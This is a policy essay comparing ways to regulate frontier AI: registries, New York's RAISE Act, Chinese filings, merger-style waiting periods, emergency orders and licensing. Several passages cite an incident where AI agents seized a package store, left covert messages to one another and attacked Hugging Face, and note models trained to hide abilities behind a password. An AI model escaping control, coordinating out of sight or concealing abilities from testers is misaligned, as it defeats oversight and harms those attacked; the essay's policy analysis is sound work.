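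## Registries of developers and models

Officials can check a developer's reports only if they know the developer exists. If Tern sends nothing, they can't tell whether it had no incidents, ignored the law or never trained a covered model. A registry makes a missing report easier to interpret because it should list every company the law covers. If ten companies have registered and nine have sent their quarterly summaries, a clerk can see which one hasn't. Officials still need another way to find companies that never registered, such as the reports on large computing clusters that President Biden's order required.

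A registry also records who is accountable for a model. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) compares this with company registration, where a business appoints an agent to receive legal papers. Without such an agent, a lawsuit is harder to begin, especially against a developer with no local office.

Finally, registration gives a company a status that it can lose, because its entry can expire or an official can remove it. Losing that status matters only if the law or the company's customers treat unlisted developers differently.

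### Firms or models

A registry of firms would have one entry for Tern, listing its owners, offices and a contact person. That entry could stay accurate for years, and the registry would also cover companies that don't release their models. A registry of models would have an entry for each model, perhaps with its training compute and test results. Officials need those details to trace an incident to a particular model, but the details go out of date whenever Tern retrains it.

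A registry of firms would have listed OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face, but perhaps not the research prototype that caused most of the damage. A registry that adds models just before release would not have listed the prototype either.

### The 2024 proposal for a model registry

McKernon and colleagues want national governments to require developers to register each qualifying model before its public release. They expect registration to show governments what the leading models can do and to let officials find the models a rule applies to. They also think it would help legislators write narrower rules later and give civil servants practice in judging technical evidence.

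Much of the entry would describe how the developer made the model: the number of parameters, the compute used in training and retraining, the amount, type and origin of the training data, and an outline of the architecture and hardware. The developer would also explain what the model does, how the company protects the model's key components, which tests it ran and the results, and how it monitors the model after release. The remaining fields would cover the company and whether the model is open source.

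Several features would limit the work of registering. The entry threshold would sit just above the models already on the market in September 2024, and developers would confirm or update their entries twice a year. They could also group related models into families and keep full details only for the most capable model on each measure. Grouping would save more effort for an incumbent with eight releases a year than for Tern, which has one. Governments would keep sensitive details confidential.

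McKernon and colleagues would fine developers a percentage of their turnover for failing to register, and would require businesses that use frontier models to check that those models are registered. The customer checks are a sensible response to a problem Guha and colleagues found with clinical trials, where officials seldom punished missing reports. A hospital that refuses to buy an unregistered model enforces the rule without waiting for a prosecutor. But Tern could not sell to that hospital until its entry appeared, so a backlog at the registry would delay it much as a licence would. An automatic receipt that counts as registration would prevent that delay. Customer checks would not cover models that a company uses only internally.

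The proposal excludes licensing and compulsory safety standards because methods for testing and securing models are still immature, so officials would be enforcing standards whose effects are poorly understood. McKernon and colleagues insist that the registry is not a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they list licensing, compulsory off switches and limits on access among the later rules it could support. This resembles the drift from registration to licensing that Friedman predicted. A legislature that wants only a registry can make this drift harder by requiring the office to accept every complete filing, so that anything stricter needs a new vote.

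### New York's RAISE Act

The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) creates a registry of firms. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs.

The act uses the same thresholds as S.B. 53, which are 10^26 operations for a model and, for a large developer, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. An earlier version defined large developers by compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Under the revenue test, Tern does not have to register, although it must publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents. If its revenue passes $500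 million during 2027, it will need a statement on file from 1 January 2028.

The regulator is a new office called DIGIT, within the state's Department of Financial Services. It opened its portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A company must set up access, confirm that the person filing is authorized to act for it, and submit the statement, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. DIGIT made its first full-time hire only in September, though other staff in the department were already working on the law, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

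The statement gives the developer's names, its main address and New York offices, and three contacts for official inquiries. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it, along with certain former owners from the past five years. A publicly traded company lists only holders of 50 per cent or more, and many companies will have none. The company renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the details change materially or the model changes owner. DIGIT publishes the list of companies that have filed, without their contacts, so journalists and rivals can also notice if a developer is missing from it.

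None of the fields in the statute describes a model. After an incident, DIGIT will know whom to call at each registered developer, but it will have to look elsewhere to learn which models the developer sells. It could require developers to list their models without a new law, because they must include whatever information the office requires in the statement.

The statute requires large developers to cover the full cost of running the scheme in "pro rata shares", with no fixed fee, but doesn't specify what the shares are proportional to. Suppose the scheme costs $10 million a year and ten companies have registered: nine incumbents with revenue of $20 billion each, and Tern with $600 million. An equal split costs each company $1 million, which is 0.17% of Tern's revenue and 0.005% of an incumbent's. If the shares are proportional to revenue, Tern pays about $33,000. The department could spare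 new entrants most of the cost by basing the shares on revenue.

Operating unregistered is illegal, but the specific penalty for it is small. After notice and a hearing, DIGIT may charge $1,000 for each day without a filing, plus any assessments owed. The daily penalty adds up to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1 per cent of revenue for the smallest company covered. The same penalty applies when a company fails to correct false information.

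The attorney general can seek much larger penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, when a large developer fails to transmit a required document. The New York State Senate's text of the amendment seems broad enough to include the disclosure statement, although National Law Review treats the two sets of penalties as separate. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). It is still unclear how the state will treat companies that do not register. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reported that a spokesperson declined to explain this when the portal opened.

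The act does not give DIGIT the power to shut down an unregistered model. The attorney general might ask a court to enforce the ban under other state law, which the act leaves in place, but nobody has tested this.

### Filing in China

China runs two procedures that English-language accounts often call by the same name. The older one is a filing for algorithms, under rules that the government issued in 2021 and put into effect in March 2022. It applies to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". According to McKernon and colleagues, its main purpose is to manage effects on public opinion and prevent social disruption, whereas New York's law covers catastrophic harms.

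In China, a provider files its name, the field in which it uses the algorithm and a self-assessment report within 10 working days of launching the service. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, or its provincial office then has 30 working days to respond. If the filing is complete, officials issue a number that the provider must display; otherwise, they return the filing with reasons. On these rules alone, the procedure is a registry, and a provider may serve customers while it waits for its number.

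The second procedure began in August 2023, when China's interim measures on generative AI took effect. They require public services that could influence opinion, which in practice include general chatbots, to undergo a security assessment as well as the algorithm filing. A developer tests its model and applies to the provincial office, which reviews the application and passes it to the CAC in Beijing. The CAC adds successful services to a public list. The measures do not cover models that a company uses only for its own research.

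China's cybersecurity standards committee described the assessment in a technical document issued in February 2024. The developer must prepare at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90 per cent of the answers in a random sample must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse. Many of the listed risks concern political content. American frontier laws have no comparable pass mark. It is much easier to set one for forbidden answers than for the chance that a model escapes its developer's control.

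The CAC reported that 302 generative AI services had completed this filing by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year. The figures do not show how many applicants failed, withdrew or were still waiting, so a refusal rate cannot be calculated from them.

Review times are also hard to establish, because the 2023 measures set no deadline for the security assessment. Baidu, a large company, demonstrated a working chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but waited for officials to clear it before opening it to the general public on 31 August. That wait of more than five months overstates the length of the review, because the measures had taken effect only two weeks before the launch.

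For a developer offering its own chatbot to the Chinese public, then, the filing works as approval.

### Telling a registry from a licence

A reader classifying a scheme should ask whether officials can reject a complete filing, whether the firm must wait for an answer, and on what grounds officials can remove the firm from the register.

| | New York registration | China's algorithm filing | China's generative AI filing |
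|---|---|---|---|
| Can officials decline a complete filing? | The statute gives no such power | Not under the 2022 rules | Yes, if the service fails its assessment |
| Must the firm wait? | No, once it has filed and paid | No, it files after launch | Yes, in practice |
| How can a firm lose its status? | The statement expires if not renewed | False papers, or closure for serious offences | Officials can suspend the service for serious breaches |
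| Entry cost | None below $500 million in revenue, then paperwork and a share of the scheme's costs | Paperwork and a self-assessment | Testing, revisions and a delay of uncertain length |

The power to decline a complete filing matters most, because a firm may also have to wait for a clerk to check a registration form or for a waiting period to end. New York's duty depends on whether a statement has been "filed" and does not mention acceptance, so a slow official should not delay a launch. DIGIT could still cause a delay if it took weeks to grant access to the portal, and a careful drafter would let companies file by email in the meantime.

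A registry gives officials the power to suspend a company's sales if they can remove the company because they think its model is dangerous, and unlisted companies cannot sell. Where officials can remove a company only for lying or failing to pay, it can stay listed by keeping its paperwork in order. New York's office cannot remove a developer on either ground, and customers cannot tell from its published list whether a registered developer has become unsafe.

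By this test, New York's registry burdens new entrants very little, but partly because it leaves challengers off the list. A company with a model above 10^26 operations and $400 million in revenue does not appear, however dangerous its model. Requiring the same short statement from every frontier developer, while charging only the large ones, would close that gap and take perhaps a few hours of Tern's time.

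China's approval process burdens a challenger much more, depending on what it builds. An application that calls a model already on the CAC's list can use a lighter registration with a provincial office. If Tern trains its own model, it must pass the full assessment before it can earn revenue from the Chinese public. It could reach the market sooner by building on an incumbent's approved model, but it would then be the incumbent's customer.

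## Notice with a waiting period and a power to stop

New York lets a registered developer launch a model at any time. A waiting period delays the launch, but officials also need the power to act on what they find. Otherwise, the developer can launch anyway when the period ends.

American merger control works this way. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (HSR), companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, then wait before completing it. According to the FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, companies before the act often completed harmful mergers before officials had properly considered them. Even when an agency later proved that a merger was illegal, legal principles often kept the court from breaking up the combined company, and customers continued to be harmed.

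### Merger notice step by step

The first step is a size test. In 2026, companies need not report a deal worth less than $133.9 million, according to Mondaq's *FTC Announces 2026 Revised Thresholds and Filing Fees for HSR Filings*. A larger deal is still exempt if the companies' revenue and assets are low enough, but this exemption ends at $535.5 million, according to Mondaq's *FTC Announces 2026 HSR Notification Thresholds and Filing Fees*. The FTC adjusts the thresholds every year in line with national output.

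The buyer and seller then usually each file a form describing the deal, their businesses and their industry. The fee ranges from $35,000 for the smallest reportable deals to $2.46 million for deals worth about $5.9 billion or more, according to Lewis Rice's *FTC Increases HSR Thresholds and Filing Fees for 2026*. It never exceeds about 0.06 per cent of the deal's value.

A complete filing starts a 30-day waiting period, or 15 days for cash tender offers and bankruptcy sales. The parties can request early termination, which lets them close sooner if granted. If neither agency acts within the period, the parties can complete the deal.

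An agency that wants to know more must send a "second request" for information and documents before the waiting period ends. The companies then have to wait until they have substantially complied with the request, which can take months, and for another 30 days after that. They may then complete the merger unless the agency has acted. To block the merger, the agency has to sue and persuade a judge that it may substantially lessen competition.

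In the fiscal year ending in September 2025, companies reported 2,006 deals. The agencies had authority to send a second request in 1,944 of them and did so in 41, or 2.1 per cent. In nearly all the other deals, the law only required companies to file a form, pay a fee and wait at most 30 days.

The few deals that draw a second request take far longer to review. Akin's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026) puts the average investigation at 9.1 months in the first half of 2026, down from more than 12 in 2025. Dechert's *DAMITT Q1 2026*, another law firm's tracker, gives 10.8 months for the first quarter, down from a record 12.3 the year before. The agencies keep most investigations confidential, so Akin counts only those that an agency or a company has disclosed. Akin's timelines also seem to start when the companies sign or announce the deal, which adds some preparation time to the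 official review.

Very few of these cases reach a judge. Akin found 16 disclosed investigations that ended in the first half of 2026, and the agencies sued in none of them. The companies were free to close 14 of the deals, seven of them after a settlement, and abandoned the other two. The threat of a lawsuit seems to account for much of the agencies' influence, though they sometimes have to sue. In August 2025 the FTC challenged a $945 million purchase of a heart-valve company by its main rival in clinical trials, and the buyer gave up after a court issued a preliminary injunction. In another case that year, over medical-device coatings, the court ruled against the FTC.

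### When filings outnumber staff

The boom of 2021 and 2022, when merger filings roughly doubled, gives some idea of what happens if an authority receives more filings than it can review.

| Fiscal year | Deals open to a second request | Second requests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,580 | 48 | 3.0% |
| 2021 | 3,413 | 66 | 1.9% |
| 2022 | 3,029 | 47 | 1.6% |

At the 2020 rate, the agencies would have sent about 92 second requests in 2022, almost twice as many as they did. Some of the gap may exist because the boom brought in a larger share of harmless deals. But a shortage of investigators would also produce a gap, because any deal that nobody had time to examine went ahead on day 31.

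A licensing system under the same pressure would have kept those companies waiting. Suppose an AI authority can review six models a quarter and receives ten. Under a waiting period, the other four reach the public unexamined each quarter, whereas under a licence they join a queue. After a year the queue holds 16 models, or eight months of work, and Tern might run out of money while it waits.

The waiting period also lets officials choose which models to examine. If they had time to review only six models out of ten, they would probably start with the most capable, and a challenger well behind the leaders would often avoid review. A licensing authority can also review weak models quickly, but it still has to issue a decision on every one.

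Early termination worked much worse during the boom because it depends on an official choosing to act. The agencies granted 861 of 1,133 requests in fiscal 2020, 5 of 1,345 in 2022, none in 2023, and 265 of 911 in 2025. If an AI law left early release to the authority's discretion, challengers might not get it when the authority was busiest. A shorter waiting period written into the statute would be safer for them.

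### Wollmann on deals that escape notice

Raising the size threshold is another way to reduce the workload. In *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), the economist Thomas Wollmann studied what happened after the main threshold for reporting a merger rose to $50 million in 2001. The change exempted many smaller deals from notice but did not alter which mergers were illegal. Wollmann compared the newly exempt deals with larger ones that companies still had to report, before and after the change. He looked separately at mergers between competitors, which are the most likely to worry an antitrust agency.

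Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors in that group rose sharply. The agencies had lost only the notice and could still have sued over any of these deals, but companies seem to have understood that the agencies were less likely to investigate without it.

More recent figures are consistent with this, though they are much weaker evidence. The agencies took action against 18 deals in fiscal 2025, and only two of them had not been reported, even though the antitrust laws also apply to unreported mergers.

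For AI, this suggests that a power to stop any model has little effect on models that developers don't have to report. Developers may also try to qualify for an exemption once it exists, as Toner and Fist expected with compute counts. The comparison with mergers is looser here, because a company that merges below the threshold gets the full benefit of its merger, while a developer that trains below 10^26 operations may end up with a weaker model. Better training methods reduce that disadvantage over time.

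### A merger-style clock for Tern

Suppose Congress copied the HSR procedure for releases of frontier models. Tern files its test results and safety measures on 1 March and may release its model on 31 March if it hears nothing. On 25 March an official asks for further tests of the model's ability to write attack software. Tern finishes them on 30 April. The authority then has a second 30 days, until 30 May, to sue. If it doesn't, Tern can launch.

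That delay would be tolerable if few developers faced it. Few companies do in merger control, because most reported deals are harmless, but a 10^26 threshold selects the models most likely to worry someone. The nearest merger equivalent is probably deals above $10 billion, of which four out of 19 (21 per cent) drew a second request in fiscal 2025. With only a handful of frontier models to review, an AI authority might well send a second request on most of them. If those reviews took nine months, as merger investigations do, Tern would launch in December, and the regime would feel much like licensing. The statute could prevent this by capping the length of the second stage or by listing what officials may ask for.

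The filing also has to contain the information a reviewer needs. The merger agencies introduced a longer form in February 2025 because they thought the old one, nearly 50 years old, provided too little information to screen modern deals within 30 days. A federal court struck down the new form a year later, and the agencies went back to accepting the old one while they appealed. If an AI authority's form left out, for example, tests of a model working as an agent, the authority could spend most of its 30 days asking for them.

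Merging companies must also keep operating separately while they wait. Three oil companies agreed to pay $5.6 million after the buyers took over much of the target's daily business before the wait ended. An AI law needs its own rule about what a developer may do during the wait. If Tern can use the model to write its own software, or give it to a hundred favoured customers as "testers", the waiting period protects much less than it seems to. But Tern has to be able to run the model to answer the authority's questions about it.

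The biggest gap is in what the authority would have to prove. Judges in merger cases apply a legal test that courts have interpreted for generations. There is still no agreed standard for AI models, so a court would have to develop much of the law as it went along. That would probably favour developers at first, because the side seeking an injunction normally bears the burden of proof.

### The executive order of June 2026

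The federal government's closest equivalent to a waiting period is voluntary. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, explains that after the access period the order envisages a narrow release to "trusted partners" that the developer chooses with the government.

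The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so Tern could decline to take part and launch on 1 April without penalty. If Tern did take part and officials found something alarming on day 20, they could ask it to hold the model back, but the order would give them no power to require it.

The access could still be useful. If the model can find flaws in the software that runs hospitals or water systems, 30 days gives their operators some time to fix them. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to check reported flaws and distribute repairs, and it envisages giving critical infrastructure operators the models themselves. OpenAI's email gave Services Australia the same benefit, but under the order the warning would come before anyone had broken in.

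Voluntary access may burden a challenger more than it appears to. Levi and colleagues think companies that stay out could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as trusted partners. They also advise developers to consider whether their staff have the security clearances needed for classified tests. A large company that already sells to the Pentagon may have cleared staff. Tern would have to find some, and until it did, it might not be able to learn how close its model was to the threshold.

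### The Senate bills

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has proposed compulsory versions. His first, in July 2026, would make developers register each frontier model and give the NSA its weights at least 21 days before putting it on the market, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. Developers that didn't comply would be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available.

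A reviewer may well learn more from three weeks with the weights than from 30 days with a paper filing, since the NSA could run its own tests. Giving the NSA the weights would also create another copy for someone to steal. The bill text from the U.S. Senate (2026) defines a frontier model by ability, and includes any model that someone "could" modify until it performs well at seriously dangerous tasks. This definition would cover a dangerous model trained with little compute, but Tern might not know whether it was covered until somebody had tried the modifications.

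Warner's second bill came in September, with Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey as co-sponsors. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* gives its title as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. The bill combines an AI Safety Board with a 45-day period of access to models. On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Ted Cruz of Texas objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Because the Senate never voted on the bill, its failure is weak evidence of how many senators would support a 45-day wait.

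A separate group of senators had been negotiating a draft bill that would have let the federal government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Those talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). One disagreement was apparently about who should hold the power to stop a model. Anthropic objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power, according to unnamed sources quoted by Punchbowl, a political news outlet, and relayed by Newsquawk (*US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*). Anthropic has since circulated its own proposal, and a House bill takes nearly the opposite approach.

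### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This power would apply to every developer above 10^26 operations, including Tern, although several of the bill's other duties depend on a developer's size.

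The Secretary can start with a provisional order, based only on a preliminary judgement. He must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too immediate to allow this. The order can be narrow. It might forbid one use of the model, cut off one group of customers, or apply only until the developer adds a particular safeguard. The order must state the conditions for lifting it.

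Suppose Tern receives a provisional order on 1 May. It has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The order lapses a week after the decision unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one. Tern should ask on the first day, because the decision is then due by 31 May. If it waits until 11 May, the decision may come as late as 10 June, and the order can last until 15 June, its 45-day limit.

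At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order and give Tern the information he relied on. But the Secretary, or a hearing officer he picks, also decides the case. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. He can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding based on the facts at the time.

Tern cannot go to court until there is a final order, unless it claims that the law or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. The court can then overturn the order only if it is "arbitrary, capricious", an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under this forgiving standard, judges check whether an official reasoned properly from the evidence rather than deciding the question afresh. If a mistaken provisional order lapses after six weeks, a judge might never review it. Such an order could put a company with one model and no other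 income out of business, and the bill offers no compensation.

The deadlines protect developers from a slow department. If Tern asks for a hearing and the Secretary hasn't ruled within 45 days, the provisional order lapses. The Secretary can't issue a final order without that ruling, and can't issue another provisional order over similar conduct unless the facts have materially changed. An understaffed Commerce Department would lose its case by default, as a merger agency does when it misses its deadline.

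Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations could lead to ten years in prison. Section 8 would also be the only route by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. In June 2026 the federal government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. If the bill became law, officials would have to follow the steps in section 8 to order another suspension on that ground.

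### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating its own draft bill in Congress. The bill covers harms of the same size as the FRONTIER Act does, and the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would need an order from a federal judge in Washington, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

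This is close to the last stage of merger control, where the agency has to win in court. But merging companies must stay separate during the review, whereas under Anthropic's draft, as Baker Botts describes it, a model could stay in use while Commerce prepared its case.

| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can halt a model | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, if Commerce asks |
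| When a court first looks | After a final order, except for constitutional claims | Before anything stops |
| If officials do nothing | The model stays in use, and any existing order lapses | The model stays in use |
| Likelier mistake | Stopping a safe model for weeks | Leaving a dangerous one running |

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. It does seem weaker on the power to stop a model, and Anthropic has an interest in that difference because it has been subject to a suspension itself. The company's defenders can argue that a judge is a sensible check on a politically appointed Secretary, who under the FRONTIER Act must consult his technical deputy but doesn't need her agreement. How much safety is lost by requiring a judge depends largely on how quickly the government can get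 an order. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours when the evidence is ready, but a department with few technical staff might need weeks to assemble it.

The Hugging Face attack allows a rough comparison. OpenAI's responders discovered that the agents controlled the package store on 5 July, six days before the attack. Both bills would require outside evaluators to report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours. If an evaluator had been present on 5 July and understood what was happening, Commerce would have known by 8 July. The Secretary could have ordered a halt that day, while under Anthropic's draft the department would have had three days to convince a judge.

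Either power might have been enough, but someone would first have had to recognise the danger, and OpenAI's own leaders had not. To use either one, Commerce would also have needed to show a risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The agents' later conduct was plainly a cyberattack, but Baker Botts notes that no incident the laboratories have disclosed has done harm on that scale. A judge asked on 8 July, before the attack had started, could easily have refused, and the Secretary might have hesitated too. A lower threshold for a short pause in internal testing would have suited this case better, and the pause would have cost OpenAI little.

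### Open weights

Neither bill, as described here, makes a developer wait before release. The FRONTIER Act requires a transparency report at or before release, so an official might first read about Tern's model on the day it launches. That may be acceptable if customers reach the model through Tern's own servers, because Tern can switch it off if the Secretary issues an order a week later, after the public has been exposed for a week.

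If Tern has published the weights, an order to Tern does not recall the copies. Section 8 covers modified versions of a suspended model and later models trained largely on its outputs, but it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts in concert with them. Someone who downloaded the weights and never dealt with Tern seems not to be bound.

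Releasing a dangerous model's weights is harder to remedy than a bad merger. Courts have been reluctant to undo completed mergers, but they can order a company to sell a factory or a subsidiary, and the harm builds up slowly as prices rise. No court can undo the release of weights, and somebody could use them within hours. Fines are also poorly suited to such releases. Under Warner's July bill, a daily fine that runs while a model "remains available" might never end for a developer that had published its weights without notice, because the developer could no longer withdraw them.

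The waiting period matters much more for open weights than for hosted models, because publishing weights is irreversible. A legislature could let Tern sell access through its own servers as soon as it had filed, give officials the power to suspend that access, and require a wait only before Tern published the weights. Tern would then have some income during the review, and officials would have evidence from real use before publication. The arrangement would be harder on a challenger whose whole plan was to win users by giving its weights away.

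It would also make the default more dangerous. If the authority doesn't examine a hosted model within 30 days, it can still do so later, but a developer can't recall weights once it has published them. Officials could review weight releases first, which is probably enough while there are few of them. A stricter rule would require the authority's approval before publication, which amounts to a licence for that one step.

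## Case-by-case licensing

A full licensing regime would extend the approval just suggested for open weights to all covered models, requiring it before release and perhaps before training. The most detailed plan, *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), adapts the process the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to approve new aircraft designs. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would run the process, starting with models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

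### Permission to train

In October, Tern submits a short first filing reporting that it plans to use 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which brings the project into the process. A Board then takes over the case and makes the decision at every later stage. The Board consists of outside machine-learning experts, the senior officials assigned to the project, and any consultants they ask for.

Next, Tern applies for authorization to train. It describes the model's design and data, the training timetable, the intended customers, the safety measures and the security of the data centre. It must also forecast how well the model will perform at several points during training, with a margin of error and reasons. For example, Tern might predict that the model will solve 40 to 50 per cent of a set of programming problems halfway through the run. The Board uses these forecasts to decide how much protection to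 require. A company pays for security it doesn't need if its forecast is too high, and risks a forced pause if it is too low.

If the model solves 65 per cent at the halfway point, Tern has to revise its later forecasts and perhaps tighten security. Salvador would allow a pause if, for example, a model matched the world's best a third of the way through training and seemed likely to improve much further. By then Tern would have spent roughly $117 million of its $350 million training budget, and it would still be paying for the data centre during the pause.

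The forecasts partly address the objection that an official who decides before training is judging an untested model, because the Board approves a prediction that it can check during the run. These checks won't help much if a dangerous ability appears between them, or if nobody thought to test for it.

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes other arrangements. One is to license the data centre, the training run and the deployment separately. A challenger might like this because it could rent computing from a company whose data centre already had a licence. Another is a single deployment licence with conditions on how the developer trained the model. That means less paperwork, but Tern might learn that its security had been inadequate only after paying for training.

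### Permission to release

While the model trains, the officials and Tern agree on what Tern will have to prove. They write a list of requirements, called the certification basis, and a plan of experiments to test each one. In aviation, these lists are very specific. Under one rule, emergency lights must give the required level of light for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA adds special conditions for designs with unusual features, such as the Airbus A380, which had 32.

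Training ends on 1 March, and Tern hands over the model and begins the experiments. Some requirements are too broad for a single test, so Tern writes a safety case for them. Tern starts with a claim, for example that the model will not materially help anyone make a biological weapon, and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. It might argue that the model refuses dangerous requests, that its monitoring catches users who get around the refusals, and that the weights are hard to steal. The officials check whether the evidence supports each claim and whether Tern has left out a route to harm. They have full access to the model and can repeat the experiments. Salvador suggests that they keep secret which ones they will repeat.

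Suppose that on 10 April the Board finds that customers can remove the refusals by training the model a little further through Tern's service. The Board can ask for more evidence or decide that the model fails the requirement as it stands. Tern could then change the model and repeat a large share of the tests, or it could withdraw the customization service without changing the model, which Salvador thinks developers may prefer. Withdrawing the service is quicker, but it would hurt Tern if customization was its main selling point.

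The final approval comes with a "model deployment card" that lists the permitted uses and makes any other deployment illegal. The card can also require monitoring, security measures and an emergency shutdown procedure.

### After the approval

Salvador's certificate has no regular renewal date, because developers replace their models quickly. Instead, the agency and the developer periodically retest the model with the newest methods for drawing out its abilities. The developer reports incidents, and inspectors visit its offices and data centres. If they find violations, the agency can fine the developer or suspend or revoke the certificate.

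This spares Tern from losing its right to sell because an official is slow to renew it. But the agency has to notice a problem before it can act, and an understaffed agency may not. A fixed expiry date would force officials to review the license again, but it would also create another queue.

A developer also needs a way to appeal. If Tern challenges a refusal in court, its model stays off the market until the judge rules, which could take longer than the review. A statute could let a different panel reconsider refusals within, say, 30 days, before the case goes to court. Revocation is easier to make fair because the agency can let the developer keep serving existing customers during the appeal, unless the danger is urgent.

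### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a much shorter plan in September 2023. As Salvador quotes it, their framework would require developers to have programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting to get a licence. Officials could audit applicants, and the public could consult a database of models and incidents.

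These conditions cover a company's conduct and set no result that a model must achieve. Tern could meet them with a good testing programme even if its model did badly in the tests, unless the agency's rules prevented this. The framework therefore looks closer to licensing the firm than to approving the product. It would be easier for officials to run than Salvador's process, but would give them less reason to examine each model closely.

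### Why a veto might be worth it

In 1937 an American company began selling a liquid version of a common drug for throat infections. Its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and smell, but nobody had tested whether the liquid was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, a chemical used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

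The company could have found the poison with an ordinary toxicity test, but no official required one. According to Salvador, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue more generally in *An FDA for AI?* that a regulator usually demands more evidence than a company would want for itself, so the company tests more than it otherwise would. Under a notification duty, Tern can file a thin report and launch anyway, but if it needs approval, any gap in the evidence delays its launch.

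Carpenter and Ezell also think drug companies behave well in front of the regulator because they will need it to approve their next product. Salvador expects this to work in AI too, since a frontier model falls behind within about a year. This incentive does not always work. Volkswagen equipped 11 million vehicles with software that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. Boeing misled the FAA during certification of the 737 MAX and later paid more than $2.5 billion. A challenger that is about to run out of money may care even less about its next application.

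Another argument for licensing is that some harm cannot be reversed or compensated. Lawsuits deter a company only if victims can prove negligence and the company can afford to compensate them. Salvador doubts that either condition holds for frontier AI. Experts understand the models too poorly to show easily what a careful developer would have done, and a large enough disaster would bankrupt the developer. Once damages exceed what the developer can pay, the threat of a lawsuit gives it no further reason to be careful.

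The risk of irreversible harm is a better argument for full licensing than the lack of evidence is. Under the 1938 drug law, a company could start selling a drug if officials did not object within 60 days. This was closer to a waiting period than to full licensing, but companies still had a reason to test their drugs because officials could refuse a poor application. A legislature that mainly wants better evidence could copy that arrangement. It needs full licensing if it considers the release of even one unexamined model unacceptable.

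### The missing tests

Carpenter and Ezell mainly object that approval works best with large samples and well-defined risks, which AI lacks. Drug regulators have records of harm going back a century. For commercial space launches, the FAA can require that the expected number of casualties from certain hazards not exceed 0.0001. Nobody can confidently calculate such a figure for a frontier model.

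Running enough trials is probably easier than making sure they predict how a model will behave in real use. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 uses, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. Running a model 30,000 times is far easier than recruiting 30,000 patients for a drug trial. But the trials have to resemble what real users will do, and the model has to behave in the test as it would outside. Researchers have already trained models that hide an ability until somebody enters a password, so a dishonest developer could do the same.

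Carpenter and Ezell also warn officials against assuming that future harms will resemble past ones. A list of requirements written in 2025 might well have covered a model escaping its test environment, but perhaps not a thousand agents leaving one another messages in a package store, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face.

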